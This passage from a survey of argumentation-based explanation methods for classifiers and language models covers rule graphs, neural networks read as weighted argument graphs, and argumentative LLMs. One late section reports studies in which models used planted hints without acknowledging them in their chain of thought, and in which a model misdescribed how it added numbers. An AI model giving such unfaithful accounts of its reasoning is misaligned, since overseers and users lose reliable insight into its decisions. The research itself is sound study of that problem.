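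The checker uses Horty's rule to compare the accepted factors with those of earlier shops. A shop is mala fide if it has all the mala fide factors of an earlier mala fide shop and no bona fide factor that the earlier shop lacked. The test for bona fide is the same with the labels swapped. If no precedent forces either label, the shop is undecided and an analyst chooses. That decision becomes a new precedent, which cannot contradict the old ones because none of them applied.

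In a sample explanation, a shop seems to be bona fide because its Chamber of Commerce number exists and its VAT number is valid, as with an earlier bona fide shop. According to the explanation, the advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, which an analyst can check by making a payment. The checker finds facts that would change its advice by using a variant of the stability test from the fraud reporting tool.

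These suggestions address a weakness in the comparison, which treats unchecked factors as absent. They also give the analyst something to do other than approve the advice. Odekerken and Bex worry that people supervising an automated system may come to rely on it too much and miss its mistakes. If the analyst knows of a relevant factor that the system lacks, they can add it to the case, and specialists can later write rules to detect it automatically.

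The explanation is faithful from the features onward, because the rules and the precedent it cites produce the advice. It doesn't cover errors made when extracting the features, though an analyst can correct those. Specialists have to write the rules by hand, as they did for the reporting tool. Odekerken and Bex think this effort is worthwhile, but they were still building the checker in 2020 and gave no figures for its accuracy.

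Mistakes in the checker could have effects beyond a single shop's record. The police can put legitimate shops on a white list that the fraud reporting tool uses. If a fraudulent shop got onto that list, the tool could advise its victims not to file a report.

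## Turning a trained classifier into a set of conflicting rules

A defence from past cases can support any prediction a classifier makes, so it gives little information about how the classifier behaves. To study that behaviour, a developer can run the trained model on many inputs, record the outputs and summarise them as if-then rules. These rules often conflict when they apply to the same input. For example, one rule may lead to approval for applicants with high incomes and another to refusal for applicants with large debts, and some applicants have both.

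Several research groups treat each rule as an argument and each disagreement between rules as an attack. The resulting graph approximates the model, so its fidelity to the model is the first thing to check.

### From a neural network to a graph

Vilone and Longo (2022), in *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method*, build one graph for a whole neural network. They extract the rules in four steps:

1. Remove one input variable at a time and retrain the network, to find out which variables its accuracy depends on.
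2. Run the network on validation data and group the cases by the class it predicts.
3. Within each group, use a clustering algorithm called OPTICS to find regions where cases lie close together.
4. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every relevant variable. These ranges become the conditions of a rule, and the predicted class becomes its conclusion.

A cluster of approved applicants might give the rule "income between €40,000 and €70,000 and debt below €15,000 ⇒ approve". Each rule describes a box around a cluster. Clusters are rarely box-shaped, so a box usually includes some empty corners, and boxes for different classes can overlap.

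The first step can drop a variable that the original network relied on, because a network retrained without it may perform just as well. If the bank's model uses postcode, for example, a retrained version might use income instead, and postcode would then be missing from the rules. Vilone and Longo reduce this risk by discarding highly correlated variables before they train the network.

The next step is to add attacks between rules, which can be rebuttals or undercuts. Each attack has a weight based on the cases that both rules cover. In Vilone and Longo's illustration, R1 attacks R2 with weight 5/7 and R2 attacks R1 with weight 2/7, as would happen if five of seven shared cases supported R1. They then set an "inconsistency budget", a cut-off for weak attacks. A budget of 55 percent keeps R1's attack (71 percent) and removes R2's (29 percent).

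To classify a new input, the program keeps only the rules whose conditions the input meets. It doesn't compute one of Dung's extensions. It ranks the rules with a "categoriser", whose usual formula is

strength(A) = 1 / (1 + the sum of the strengths of A's attackers).

A rule with no attackers has strength 1. The strongest rule determines the class. If several rules tie for strongest, the class with the most rules among them is chosen. If the classes also tie, there is no conclusion. The ranking does not use the weights, so an attack that barely passes the cut-off counts as much as one that every shared case supports.

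### Three rules and three applicants

Suppose the bank extracts three rules from its model:

- R1: high income ⇒ approve
- R2: large debt ⇒ refuse
- R3: long employment ⇒ approve

The model refused eight of the ten validation cases that meet both R1 and R2, so R2 attacks R1 with weight 0.8 and R1 attacks R2 with weight 0.2. It split evenly on the cases that meet both R2 and R3, so those two rules attack each other with weight 0.5. A budget of 40 percent removes only R1's attack on R2.

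| Rules the applicant meets | Grounded extension | Result under grounded semantics | Result under the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | {R2} | refuse | refuse |
| R2 and R3 | ∅ | undecided | no conclusion |
| R1, R2 and R3 | ∅ | undecided | approve |

For the first applicant, R2 has no remaining attacker and defeats R1, so R2 determines the class. For the second, grounded semantics accepts neither rule, which is reasonable because the model put some such people in each class.

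The choice of method matters a lot for the third applicant. All three rules tie at a strength of about 0.62, so "approve" wins by two rules to one. But one of those two is R1, which lost to R2 in eight cases out of ten. The program counted R1 as a full vote for approval even though it is usually wrong when the applicant has large debt.

Raising the budget to 55 percent removes both attacks between R2 and R3. Grounded semantics then accepts both rules for the second applicant, although one leads to refusal and the other to approval. The ranking still gives no conclusion for the second applicant, and now gives none for the third either.

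Vilone and Longo (2023), in *An examination of the effect of the inconsistency budget*, varied the budget from 10 to 90 percent on five datasets. The budget had little effect overall, and most changes occurred above 50 percent, where the number of deleted attacks rose sharply. The loan example suggests why. If the weights of the two attacks in a pair add up to one, a budget below 50 percent can delete at most one of the attacks, while a higher budget can delete both and leave the conflict out of the graph.

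### Fewer rules, lower fidelity

The 2022 experiment compared the graphs with decision trees, which people generally consider easy to read. The tasks ranged from predicting credit card defaults to identifying which of 12 scribes copied a page of a medieval Bible.

| Dataset | Cases | Input features | Classes | Network's validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 14 | 2 | 79% |
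| Avila (scribes) | 20,867 | 10 | 12 | 91% |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 23 | 2 | 79% |
| Hotel bookings | 119,385 | 23 | 3 | 59% |
| Online shopper intention | 12,330 | 17 | 2 | 87% |

Vilone and Longo used eight measures. Four describe the rules themselves: their number, their length, how much they overlap, and the share of classes they can predict. The other four are fidelity, accuracy on the true labels, the share of cases the rules cover, and robustness, meaning whether predictions stay the same after small changes to the input.

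Vilone and Longo found that the graph usually needed fewer rules than the tree but needed further work to match it on other measures, including fidelity. They also saw a trade-off, since larger rule sets scored higher on those measures.

The two results are therefore probably connected. A tree divides the inputs into regions that never overlap, so it needs many branches to follow a slanted boundary between classes. Overlapping boxes can cover the same inputs with fewer rules, but each overlap then has to get a single verdict. In the loan example, if the rules refused everyone who meets only R1 and R2, they would misdescribe the model whenever the model approved such a person.

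A fairer test would prune the tree until it had as many rules as the graph, then compare fidelity. If the pruned tree still matched the network better, the attacks would have given the graph no advantage in compactness. Even perfect fidelity would be of little use on hotel bookings, where the network was wrong on about 41 percent of the validation cases.

### Starting from a tree

*A novel structured argumentation framework for improved explainability of classification tasks* (Rizzo and Longo, 2023) also avoids losing fidelity. It converts a decision tree into an "extended argumentative decision graph" that gives the same predictions as the tree under grounded semantics. Each link in the tree first becomes an argument with one condition. If the link ends in a prediction, the argument's conclusion is the predicted class. Otherwise, the argument has no conclusion and serves only to attack other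 arguments.

The program then shrinks the graph. It removes branches that lead to the same class anyway, and it merges arguments that have the same conclusion, attackers and targets by joining their conditions with "or". It also removes arguments that only attack, adding the negation of their condition to each argument they attacked. For example, if "low income" attacks "no missed payments ⇒ approve", the program can replace both with "no missed payments and income not low ⇒ approve".

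Rizzo and Longo ran the conversion 100 times on each of four datasets. The table gives the midpoints of their 95 percent confidence intervals, with arguments and attacks rounded to whole numbers. The number of leaves (end points of the tree) follows from the number of nodes they report.

| | Cars | Census | Bank | Myocardial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the tree | about 14 | about 14 | 8 | 8 |
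| Arguments in the graph | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Attacks in the graph | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Average path length in the tree | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average conditions per argument | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The graphs are smaller than the trees, but part of the reduction comes from removing redundant branches, which would shrink the trees too. On the bank data, seven arguments replace eight leaves. Because the program removes attacks by adding conditions, the result can be close to an ordinary list of rules, as with the myocardial graph, which has about one attack.

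A path through a tree gives an answer by itself, whereas a reader of the graph may have to check several arguments against each other. Rizzo and Longo conclude that their figures don't show which is easier to understand, and they did not test readers. Their graphs do compare well with those from an earlier method that didn't use a tree. On the census data, that method needed 21 arguments and 78 attacks for similar accuracy.

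The input here is a tree, which was already readable. To explain a neural network this way, a developer could train the tree on the network's outputs and then convert it. The graph would be exactly as faithful to the network as the tree is, so improving its fidelity would require a better tree.

### Explaining one prediction at a time

A single graph that explains a whole model has to be accurate for every input. EVAX has an easier task because it explains individual predictions. Van Lente (2022) designed it for people affected by a decision in a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Everyday Argumentative Explanations for AI*, drawing on Miller's findings on everyday explanation, described earlier. EVAX needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and the user can adjust the size of the explanation.

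EVAX reached an average fidelity of 0.95 over four datasets and four kinds of model, so in roughly one case in twenty the explanation's prediction differed from the model's output. This score is not directly comparable with Vilone and Longo's results, because their rules have to describe the whole network at once. Van Lente also checked EVAX's explanations against the properties of everyday explanations, but this assessed the design and doesn't show that lay readers understood them.

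*An A-Star Algorithm for Argumentative Rule Extraction* (Alcaraz, Kaliski and Leturc) presents ARIA, a 2025 method that combines a general graph with individual explanations and uses grounded semantics. ARIA starts from a record of a black box's decisions, such as when an autonomous car braked, and searches for an attack graph that reproduces them. The arguments are single facts, such as "safety is high", plus one target argument that stands for the decision. Another special argument attacks the target by default, so a fact can support the decision by attacking that argument.

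For each input, the program deletes the facts that don't hold and computes the grounded extension of what is left. The answer is yes if the target is in the extension and no otherwise. In an example about rating cars, having three doors would normally rule out the top rating, but one three-door car still gets it because it has at least five seats, which defeats the objection. This is reinstatement, and a reader can see that the number of seats matters because of the number of doors.

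The yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a target that an accepted argument defeats from one that is undecided, because both count as "no". A developer could easily report the two separately. Alcaraz and colleagues use the graph to justify a decision only when the graph's answer matches the black box's. They report high accuracy on datasets whose features take a few fixed values. Accuracy would equal fidelity if the labels were a black box's decisions, but most of their tests used the ordinary labels of standard benchmark datasets.

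### Better ways to settle conflicts

Other recent work focuses on how to handle conflicting rules. Ordinary rule systems often resolve these conflicts by weighted vote. In *A Novel Integration of Data-Driven Rule Generation and Computational Argumentation*, Rizzo, Verda and colleagues (2024) compared argumentation with a vote that weighted each rule by how many cases it covered and how often it was wrong. The two methods gave comparable results on two-class problems.

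*Computational argumentation and automatic rule-generation for explainable data-driven modeling* (Longo, Berretta and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up, moved to problems with more than two classes and reported more encouraging results. In one example, argumentation raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, from 0.85 to 0.99 with the same set of rules, but results improved only on certain datasets. Both studies learned rules from labelled data, with no trained model to explain, so the gain is in accuracy. Running the same method on a neural network's outputs could show whether fidelity improves as well.

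Repairing the rules can also reduce the number of attacks needed. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, generate one rule for each case and look for contradictions among the rules of neighbouring cases. Two rules contradict each other if they predict different classes and at least 1 percent of the nearby cases covered by either rule are covered by both. The program finds the single condition that best separates the disputed cases and adds it to the rule that is too general, provided that rule still covers the case it was made for.

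Across 1,350 settings, this reduced their contradiction score by an average of 10.58 percent, so most of the measured contradiction remained. Bobek and Mozolewski say that fidelity was preserved, but they measured it against the true labels rather than the model's outputs, which makes it closer to accuracy.

*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, May 2026) uses causal discovery algorithms to find causal relationships between variables, then derives the attacks and supports from them. This could give more sensible explanations than overlapping boxes do, but the classifier doesn't necessarily use real-world causes, so fidelity would still need a separate test.

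### When the attacks are worth having

Compared with a tree or a weighted vote, attacks mainly add a record of the defeated rules. The first loan applicant could learn from a path through a tree which conditions led to refusal. The attack from R2 to R1 also shows that their income counted towards approval and that their debt overrode it. Grounded semantics can also leave a case undecided, as with the second applicant, whereas a tree always gives an answer. But a developer who counts undecided cases as disagreements will get a lower fidelity score, and may be tempted to break ties just to raise it.

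A problem arises when the graph and the model disagree. Suppose the model approves an applicant who meets only R1 and R2. The officer then has an approval from the model and an argument for refusal from the graph. The argument isn't good evidence that the model made a mistake, because the rules only summarise the model's past outputs and this applicant may be an exception they don't cover. It would be safer to withhold the explanation and tell the officer why. At a fidelity of 95 percent, a bank with 20,000 applications would have about 1,000 without an explanation, and many of them would probably be unusual cases, where an officer most needs one.

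An officer who thinks that savings should offset debt can contest R2 by adding an argument that undercuts it. Rizzo and Longo see this ease of adding knowledge as an advantage of graphs over trees. But adding an argument doesn't change the bank's model, so the edited graph may give better verdicts while describing the model less accurately. If the bank wants officers' corrections to affect decisions, it has to retrain the model or use the graph to make the decisions.

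## Neural networks read as weighted argument graphs

Rules extracted from a classifier's outputs summarise what the classifier does but not how. For one common kind of neural network, a developer can instead redraw the whole computation as an argument graph that always gives the same result as the network. Dung's frameworks are too simple for this because they contain only attacks and sort arguments into three groups, whereas one neuron can raise or lower another's activation by any amount.

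### Supports and strengths

Argumentation researchers had already added supports and numbers to Dung's frameworks for other reasons, which *A Little of That Human Touch* (Rago, 2024) reviews. In a Dung framework, the only way to help an argument is to attack its attackers. But a payslip that backs up a claim about someone's job (support) is different from a payroll file that refutes an objection to that claim (defence). Rago cites user studies by Polberg and Hunter in which people treated support and defence as distinct. Numbers let a graph represent uncertainty and outside information, such as how many people voted for an argument on social media.

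A weighted argument graph, called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) in the literature, has these parts:

- A set of arguments.
- A base score for each argument, usually between 0 and 1. This is the argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are counted.
- Attacks and supports between arguments. In the version used for neural networks, each has a weight, which is negative for an attack and positive for a support.

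A gradual semantics is a rule that turns these numbers into a final strength for every argument. It usually first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number, then uses that number to adjust the argument's base score.

*Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) gives the example of an investor deciding whether to buy or sell a company's shares. One expert recommends selling. Two others dispute that expert's premises and recommend buying. "Buy" and "sell" attack each other, so confidence in one lowers confidence in the other, and the investor can compare their final strengths.

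In Dung's semantics, a single accepted attacker defeats an argument, whereas in a gradual semantics strong supporters can outweigh the attacker. A gradual semantics therefore suits decisions that depend on a balance of evidence, but it poorly fits rules with strict exceptions, such as the police tool's rule that a withdrawn complaint normally ends a case.

### A neuron as an argument

Potyka's result concerns multilayer perceptrons, which have an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results, adds a learned constant called a bias, and passes the total through an activation function. Potyka uses the logistic function, φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which keeps every value between 0 and 1.

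Potyka defines a gradual semantics that does the same calculation. If β(a) is the base score of argument a, and w(b, a) is the weight of the edge from b to a, then

strength(a) = φ( ln(β(a) / (1 − β(a))) + Σ w(b, a) · strength(b) ),

where the sum covers all attackers and supporters of a. The logarithm converts the base score into a bias. If a has no attackers or supporters, the sum is zero and the formula returns the base score. The translation is then direct:

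| In the network | In the graph |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Argument |
| Input value | Base score of an input argument |
| Bias θ of any other neuron | Base score φ(θ) |
| Negative weight | Attack |
| Positive weight | Support |
| Activation | Final strength |

Suppose a loan network has two inputs, income and debt, both scaled between 0 and 1. They feed one hidden neuron h, which feeds the output "approve". The weights into h are +3 from income and −2 from debt, and h's bias is −1. The weight from h to the output is +5, and the output's bias is −2. An applicant has an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.5.

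1. The base score of h is φ(−1) = 0.27, and that of "approve" is φ(−2) = 0.12.
2. Income supports h with 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and debt attacks it with 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The sum is 1.4.
3. The final strength of h is φ(−1 + 1.4) = φ(0.4) = 0.60.
4. h supports "approve" with 5 × 0.60 = 2.99, using the unrounded value of h. The final strength of "approve" is φ(−2 + 2.99) = 0.73.

If the bank approves anyone who scores above 0.5, this applicant gets the loan. With no debt, h would rise to 0.80 and "approve" to 0.88. With a debt of 1.0, h would fall to 0.35 and "approve" to 0.44, so the bank would refuse the loan. Debt lowers the score of "approve" indirectly, by weakening h, the only argument that supports it.

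Potyka also checked the semantics against 14 properties that argumentation researchers consider desirable. For instance, a new attacker should never make an argument stronger, and an attacker and a supporter of equal strength should cancel out. The semantics satisfies all of them, with one exception when a base score is exactly 0 or 1, because such a score can never change. Some semantics designed for argument graphs do worse. Under DF-QuAD, for example, if an argument has an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1, it stays at its base score regardless of its other attackers and supporters.

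These properties show that "attack" and "support" are reasonable names for the edges, at least while all values are between 0 and 1. Developers often rescale inputs so that below-average values are negative. A negative weight multiplied by a negative input then raises the receiving neuron's activation, so an edge drawn as an attack would support its target.

Feed-forward networks contain no loops, so one pass from inputs to outputs gives every argument's final strength. Potyka's semantics also covers graphs with loops, where repeated updates might never settle. The updates are guaranteed to settle if the largest weight times the largest number of edges into any argument is below 4.

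The translation has no approximation error, but Potyka doubted that it would immediately help people in machine learning. Networks read this way "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density". A modest loan network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and one output becomes a graph of 121 arguments and 3,550 attacks and supports. That is too much for a loan officer to read, and many networks are far larger.

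### Merging similar neurons

*SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) shrinks the network before translating it. It runs the network on a dataset, groups hidden neurons in the same layer that tend to have similar activations, and replaces each group with one neuron. The merged neuron's bias and incoming weights are averages over the group, and its outgoing weights are sums. Potyka's translation then turns the smaller network into a weighted argument graph. A developer can make one graph for the whole dataset, or a local one that gives more weight to cases near the one being explained.

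If two neurons always have the same activation, merging them into one and adding their outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. But the merger can hide an attack. If one neuron supports "approve" with weight +3 and the other attacks it with weight −1, the merged neuron supports it with weight +2, and the graph no longer contains the attack.

SpArX needs two measures of error because a small graph can match the network's outputs without matching its internal workings. Both are sums of squared differences, so lower is better:

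- Input-output unfaithfulness compares the outputs of the original network with those of the merged one.
- Structural unfaithfulness compares each hidden neuron's activation with that of the merged neuron that replaced it.

Ayoobi and colleagues compared SpArX with HAP, a network-pruning method, and with LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. Rago reports that SpArX was more faithful than these baselines. LIME has no hidden layers, so a comparison with it can only cover the outputs. Ayoobi and colleagues give the size of their graphs as a compression ratio, which makes it hard to tell whether their explanations are larger or smaller than LIME's. They left studies with human readers to future work.

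In the loan network above, 80 percent compression would leave ten neurons in each hidden layer. The number of routes from any one input to the output would fall from 2,500 to 100. The graph would have 41 arguments and 310 edges, which are still too many edges to read.

#### What the merger loses

Errors also build up with depth. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, noted that SpArX groups each layer's neurons by their activations in the original network, even though merging the earlier layers slightly changes the values those neurons receive. Their version merges one layer, then recomputes the activations before merging the next. In tests on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases, using networks with 5, 10 or 20 hidden layers, it reduced both kinds of error in every setting. With 20 layers of 100 neurons, it mainly improved the match with the outputs. Input-output unfaithfulness fell by about a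 fifth, from 0.0131 to 0.0104, while structural unfaithfulness fell by only about 6 percent, from 0.4342 to 0.4084.

The 2025 workshop paper *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (Peacock, Mansi and colleagues) tested more directly whether the smaller graph gives the same explanation as the full one. It scored each argument and edge by its influence on the output, before and after merging, then checked how many of the ten most influential ones were still in the top ten.

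| Share of the top ten that stayed | Iris | Diabetes | Cancer | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, 40% compression | 61% | 75% | 68% | 79% |
| Arguments, 80% compression | 73% | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| Edges, 40% compression | 32% | 30% | 23% | 42% |
| Edges, 80% compression | 39% | 49% | 28% | 62% |

Compression keeps most of the important arguments but loses most of the important edges. Some figures improve with compression, probably because a graph with few edges left has few outside its top ten. The tests are also limited, because the edge scores come from very small networks, with two to ten neurons per layer, and both kinds of score ignore the edges' weights. Peacock and colleagues suggest that a better way of combining the scores of merged edges might show less damage. Still, the edges make the graph argumentative. If they change this much, a sentence such as "debt counts against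 h" might describe the small graph and not the network.

An example in the same paper shows how much merging neurons can change a network's internal values. The network identifies species of iris and has two neurons in its first hidden layer and three in its second. When each hidden layer is merged into a single neuron, the three outputs barely change, but a second-layer neuron with an activation of 1.00 becomes part of a merged argument with a strength of 0.0001.

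Peacock and colleagues also tested contesting, using a method that searches for edge weights that would give the output a strength the user chooses. They ran it on the small graph, spread the new weights evenly over the original edges, and checked the original network. The output reached the chosen strength in only 2 to 21 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and the compression, though it usually moved closer. An officer who corrects the small graph therefore can't assume that the correction will work in the bank's model. Using the edited weights as the starting point for a search on the full network did cut the average running time by 43 to 87 percent for networks with at least 500 edges and 90 percent compression.

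### Building the graph from chosen layers

In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) avoid most of the network's neurons in another way, by building a graph from a few layers that a person might be able to interpret. They attach a picture or some text to each hidden node. Each graph explains one prediction.

The main example sorts news articles into four topics, including business. The network reads up to 150 words and passes them through 20 filters, each of which responds to certain short phrases. The graph has three levels: words, filters and the predicted topic. Layer-wise relevance propagation determines whether each edge is an attack or a support and how strong each argument is. It starts with the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that fed it. The strengths therefore come from the network, and the graph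 doesn't calculate its own output.

For one article the graph had 73 arguments, so the display shows only the three strongest supporters and three strongest attackers of the predicted topic. Each filter appears as a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most in 1,000 training articles. Clicking a cloud highlights the words in the article that supported or attacked that filter.

The same approach scales to VGG16, a large image classifier, but only by leaving out much more. This version has no attacks. The graph for one image had 1,472,224 arguments, nearly all of them pixels paired with filters, and the display showed eight of the 512 filters.

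Albini and colleagues argue that an explanation should reflect how a network reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. To show that this process varies, they compared pairs of similar inputs that received similar outputs, such as an article and a copy machine-translated into French and back. Across networks for text, images and tables, the activations in the chosen middle layer still differed by 19 to 41 percent on average. An explanation limited to inputs and outputs could miss these differences. When the activations were also similar, the differences between the explanations shrank by 32 to 56 percent. This result is encouraging but unsurprising, since the strengths in the graph are calculated from the activations.

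#### What the user tests found

Albini and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Almost none had experience with language processing, and all worked with the news classifier.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Match a filter's word cloud to a topic | Over 97% chose a topic that the filter strongly supported |
| Match a phrase that activates a filter to a topic | Over 96% chose a topic that it strongly supported |
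| Choose which of four phrases fits a word cloud | 65.5% correct (25% by guessing) |
| Choose which of two words fits a filter | 85% correct (50% by guessing) |
| Predict the topic from the strongest supporter and attacker, without seeing the article | Over 80% correct |

The last result is the most relevant to explanation, because participants used part of the graph to predict what the network would do. But word clouds make this task easy. A reader who sees a cloud full of football terms can guess the topic is sport without understanding what an attack is. A comparison group that saw only the supporting cloud would have shown how much the attacker added.

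The participants also compared the graphs with LIME and SHAP, which both score input features. They thought the graphs gave significantly more insight into how the network worked, and they trusted the graphs significantly more than SHAP's explanations but not significantly more than LIME's. These ratings are opinions, and fewer than 12 percent of the participants said they had expertise in machine learning, so most could not have known whether the insight was real.

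The tests used only articles that the network had classified with a probability above 95 percent. Albini and colleagues set this threshold because, when a less confident prediction comes with an implausible explanation, it is unclear whether the network or the explanation is at fault. This control is sensible, but it leaves out the cases where people most need an explanation. It would have excluded the paper's sample article, which the network classified as "Business" with a probability of 65 percent.

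### What does a neuron claim?

Potyka's translation is the most faithful explanation of an existing model covered so far. Every number in the graph is a number in the network, and the edges show how each one was computed. The classifier built from past cases and the police tool are just as faithful, but people designed those as argumentation systems to make the decision.

Unlike an ASPIC+ argument, a neuron in this graph has no stated content to dispute. The ASPIC+ argument from a payslip to a stable job has a premise, a rule and a conclusion, and an officer can dispute each of them. The payslip may be forged, or the job may end next month. The number in "Neuron 17 has strength 0.60" is certainly correct, but it isn't a claim about the applicant that the officer could dispute. In the tiny network above, someone might label h "can afford the loan", since income supports it and debt attacks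 it. That label is a guess about what the neuron stands for, and with 20 inputs there may be no good guess.

A neuron still qualifies as one of Dung's abstract arguments, but it doesn't stand for a sentence that someone wrote down. In the loan disputes, each argument did, so the officer could go back and read the sentence.

The base score has a similar problem. It is supposed to express how plausible an argument is before anyone considers the others, and an expert could defend such a judgement. But Kim and Lee point out that a network's parameters start from random values, so a bias used as a base score doesn't express a prior judgement.

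An officer who contests an ASPIC+ argument by removing the premise "there is an error in the credit file" changes one applicant's case. Weakening the network's edge from debt to h is closer to retraining than to an objection, because it changes the decision rule for every applicant. In a real network, the same edge may also help with cases the officer has never seen.

The exact graph is still useful for auditing. To check whether a loan model uses postcode, an auditor can follow every path from that input to the output and add up the effects. The auditor could do the same calculation with the original weights; the translation adds a vocabulary and some proven properties.

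Word clouds give a reader something to assess, but the graph is then reliable only if these labels are accurate. A filter's cloud shows what activated it in a sample of training articles. The filter might respond to something else in a new article, which would make the label wrong even if the arithmetic was correct. Rago also holds that an argument graph is not a sufficient explanation by itself, but that someone can use it to produce one in a format that suits the user.

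### Giving the nodes readable content

Potyka suggested working in the other direction, by translating a small graph of human-written arguments into a sparse network and letting training set the weights and base scores. Each node would initially match its label, but training could change what the node represents.

Recent work has tried other ways to put readable content into the nodes. In 2024 Rago knew of no argumentative representation of the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) built one for questions with a true-or-false answer. Each argument is a hidden state, the list of numbers a model holds for one word or word fragment at one layer. The matrix that normally turns the last layer into words can also be applied to earlier layers, so a program can read whether each hidden state leans towards "True" or "False". Hidden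 states support each other if they lean the same way and attack each other if they lean opposite ways.

Strengths here run from −1 (false) to 1 (true). If τ is an argument's initial strength and E is the sum of the final strengths of the arguments feeding into it, then

final strength = tanh(E) + τ · (1 − tanh(|E|)).

The function tanh maps any real number to a value between −1 and 1. The argument's strength stays close to its base score when E is near zero, but the other arguments determine it when E is large.

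For LLaMA-13B, a small and old model by 2026 standards, the graph's answer matched the model's in up to 97 percent of cases. This measures fidelity, but it is hard to judge without a simple baseline. The hidden states just before the output probably already carry information about the model's answer, so predicting it from one of them might work nearly as well.

The nodes now have a little content, but a hidden state that leans towards "True" indicates a verdict and no reason for it, and Chen and colleagues themselves call the arguments metaphorical. The graph is still useful without reasons, because across their tests heavy disagreement in the middle layers was the best predictor that the model's answer was a hallucination. For example, when the model accepted the false claim that J is the most common letter in written English, the graph for that claim was full of conflict. An officer could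 use such disagreement as a warning to check an answer, though it wouldn't show what to check.

In *Deep Arguing*, Gould and Toni (2026) use training examples as arguments instead of neurons. They object that reading networks as argument graphs "does not translate the representation of hidden neurons to meaningful concepts". As in AA-CBR, the arguments are training examples, and a new case attacks the ones that are irrelevant to it. Unlike in AA-CBR, neural networks learn the base scores and edges, and an example can also support others with the same label. Each class has its own target argument, and the model predicts the class whose target has the greatest final strength.

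This extends a 2025 system described in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*. Gould and Toni changed the edges so that two similar examples can't attack each other, and clustered the examples to reduce their number. They report accuracy competitive with ordinary neural networks on tables and images, including CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

Because the graph produces the prediction, the explanation is faithful to that step. A person can also examine the nodes. In a bank's version, they would be past applicants whose files a loan officer could open. The edges are harder to assess. One example attacks another strongly if it is more "exceptional", which a neural network computes by comparing hidden features of the two. The officer would learn that one past applicant counted against another, with a weight of perhaps 0.4, but not what about them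 made the difference. The system also replaces the bank's classifier, so it can't explain the decisions of a model already in use.

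## Language models that argue for and against a claim

A language model can produce reasons in plain sentences, unlike a neuron or a similarity weight. Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In experiments, this text often leaves out something that affected the answer, so a credit officer who reads it may still have a use for an argument graph.

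The usual experiment adds a hint to a question and, when the model uses the hint, checks whether its reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this with multiple-choice questions and hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief.

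In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the cases where it changed their answer. They mentioned it far more often in their working (about 87.5 percent) than in the answer text (about 28.6 percent), which may be all a user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, of 10,506 answers influenced by a hint, 11.8 percent had no acknowledgement of it in either the working or the answer text.

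These rates are rough. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Planted hints are artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tested models without them, also found reasoning that left out important parts of a decision.

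*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku partly relied on a memorised pattern for adding numbers of about that size when it added 36 and 59. When asked how it got the answer, however, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. It classified 217 as making a central claim that depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

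### Letting a formula decide

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, take the final decision away from the model. Their "argumentative LLMs", or ArgLLMs, check a claim in three steps:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. It may decline if it finds no convincing argument. In a deeper version, it then does the same for each of those two arguments, which gives a graph of seven arguments including the claim.
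2. In separate prompts, the model rates from 0 to 100 percent how compelling each argument is. These ratings become the base scores in a weighted argument graph. The claim's own base score is either 0.5 or the model's rating of the claim.
3. A fixed formula computes the claim's final strength. Above 0.5, the verdict is "true"; otherwise it is "false".

The formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines an argument's attackers into one number, A. If their strengths are v₁, …, vₙ, then

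A = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ),

or 0 if there are no attackers. The supporters give a number S in the same way. An argument with base score b then has the final strength

- b − b × (A − S) if the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters (A ≥ S);
- b + (1 − b) × (S − A) if the supporters are stronger (S > A).

Attackers therefore pull an argument towards 0 and supporters pull it towards 1, in proportion to the difference between them.

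Suppose the claim that a loan applicant can afford the repayments has a base score of 0.5. The supporting argument, that the applicant's income covers the repayments, has a strength of 0.8. The attacking argument, that the applicant was out of work in March, has a strength of 0.6. The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the verdict is "true".

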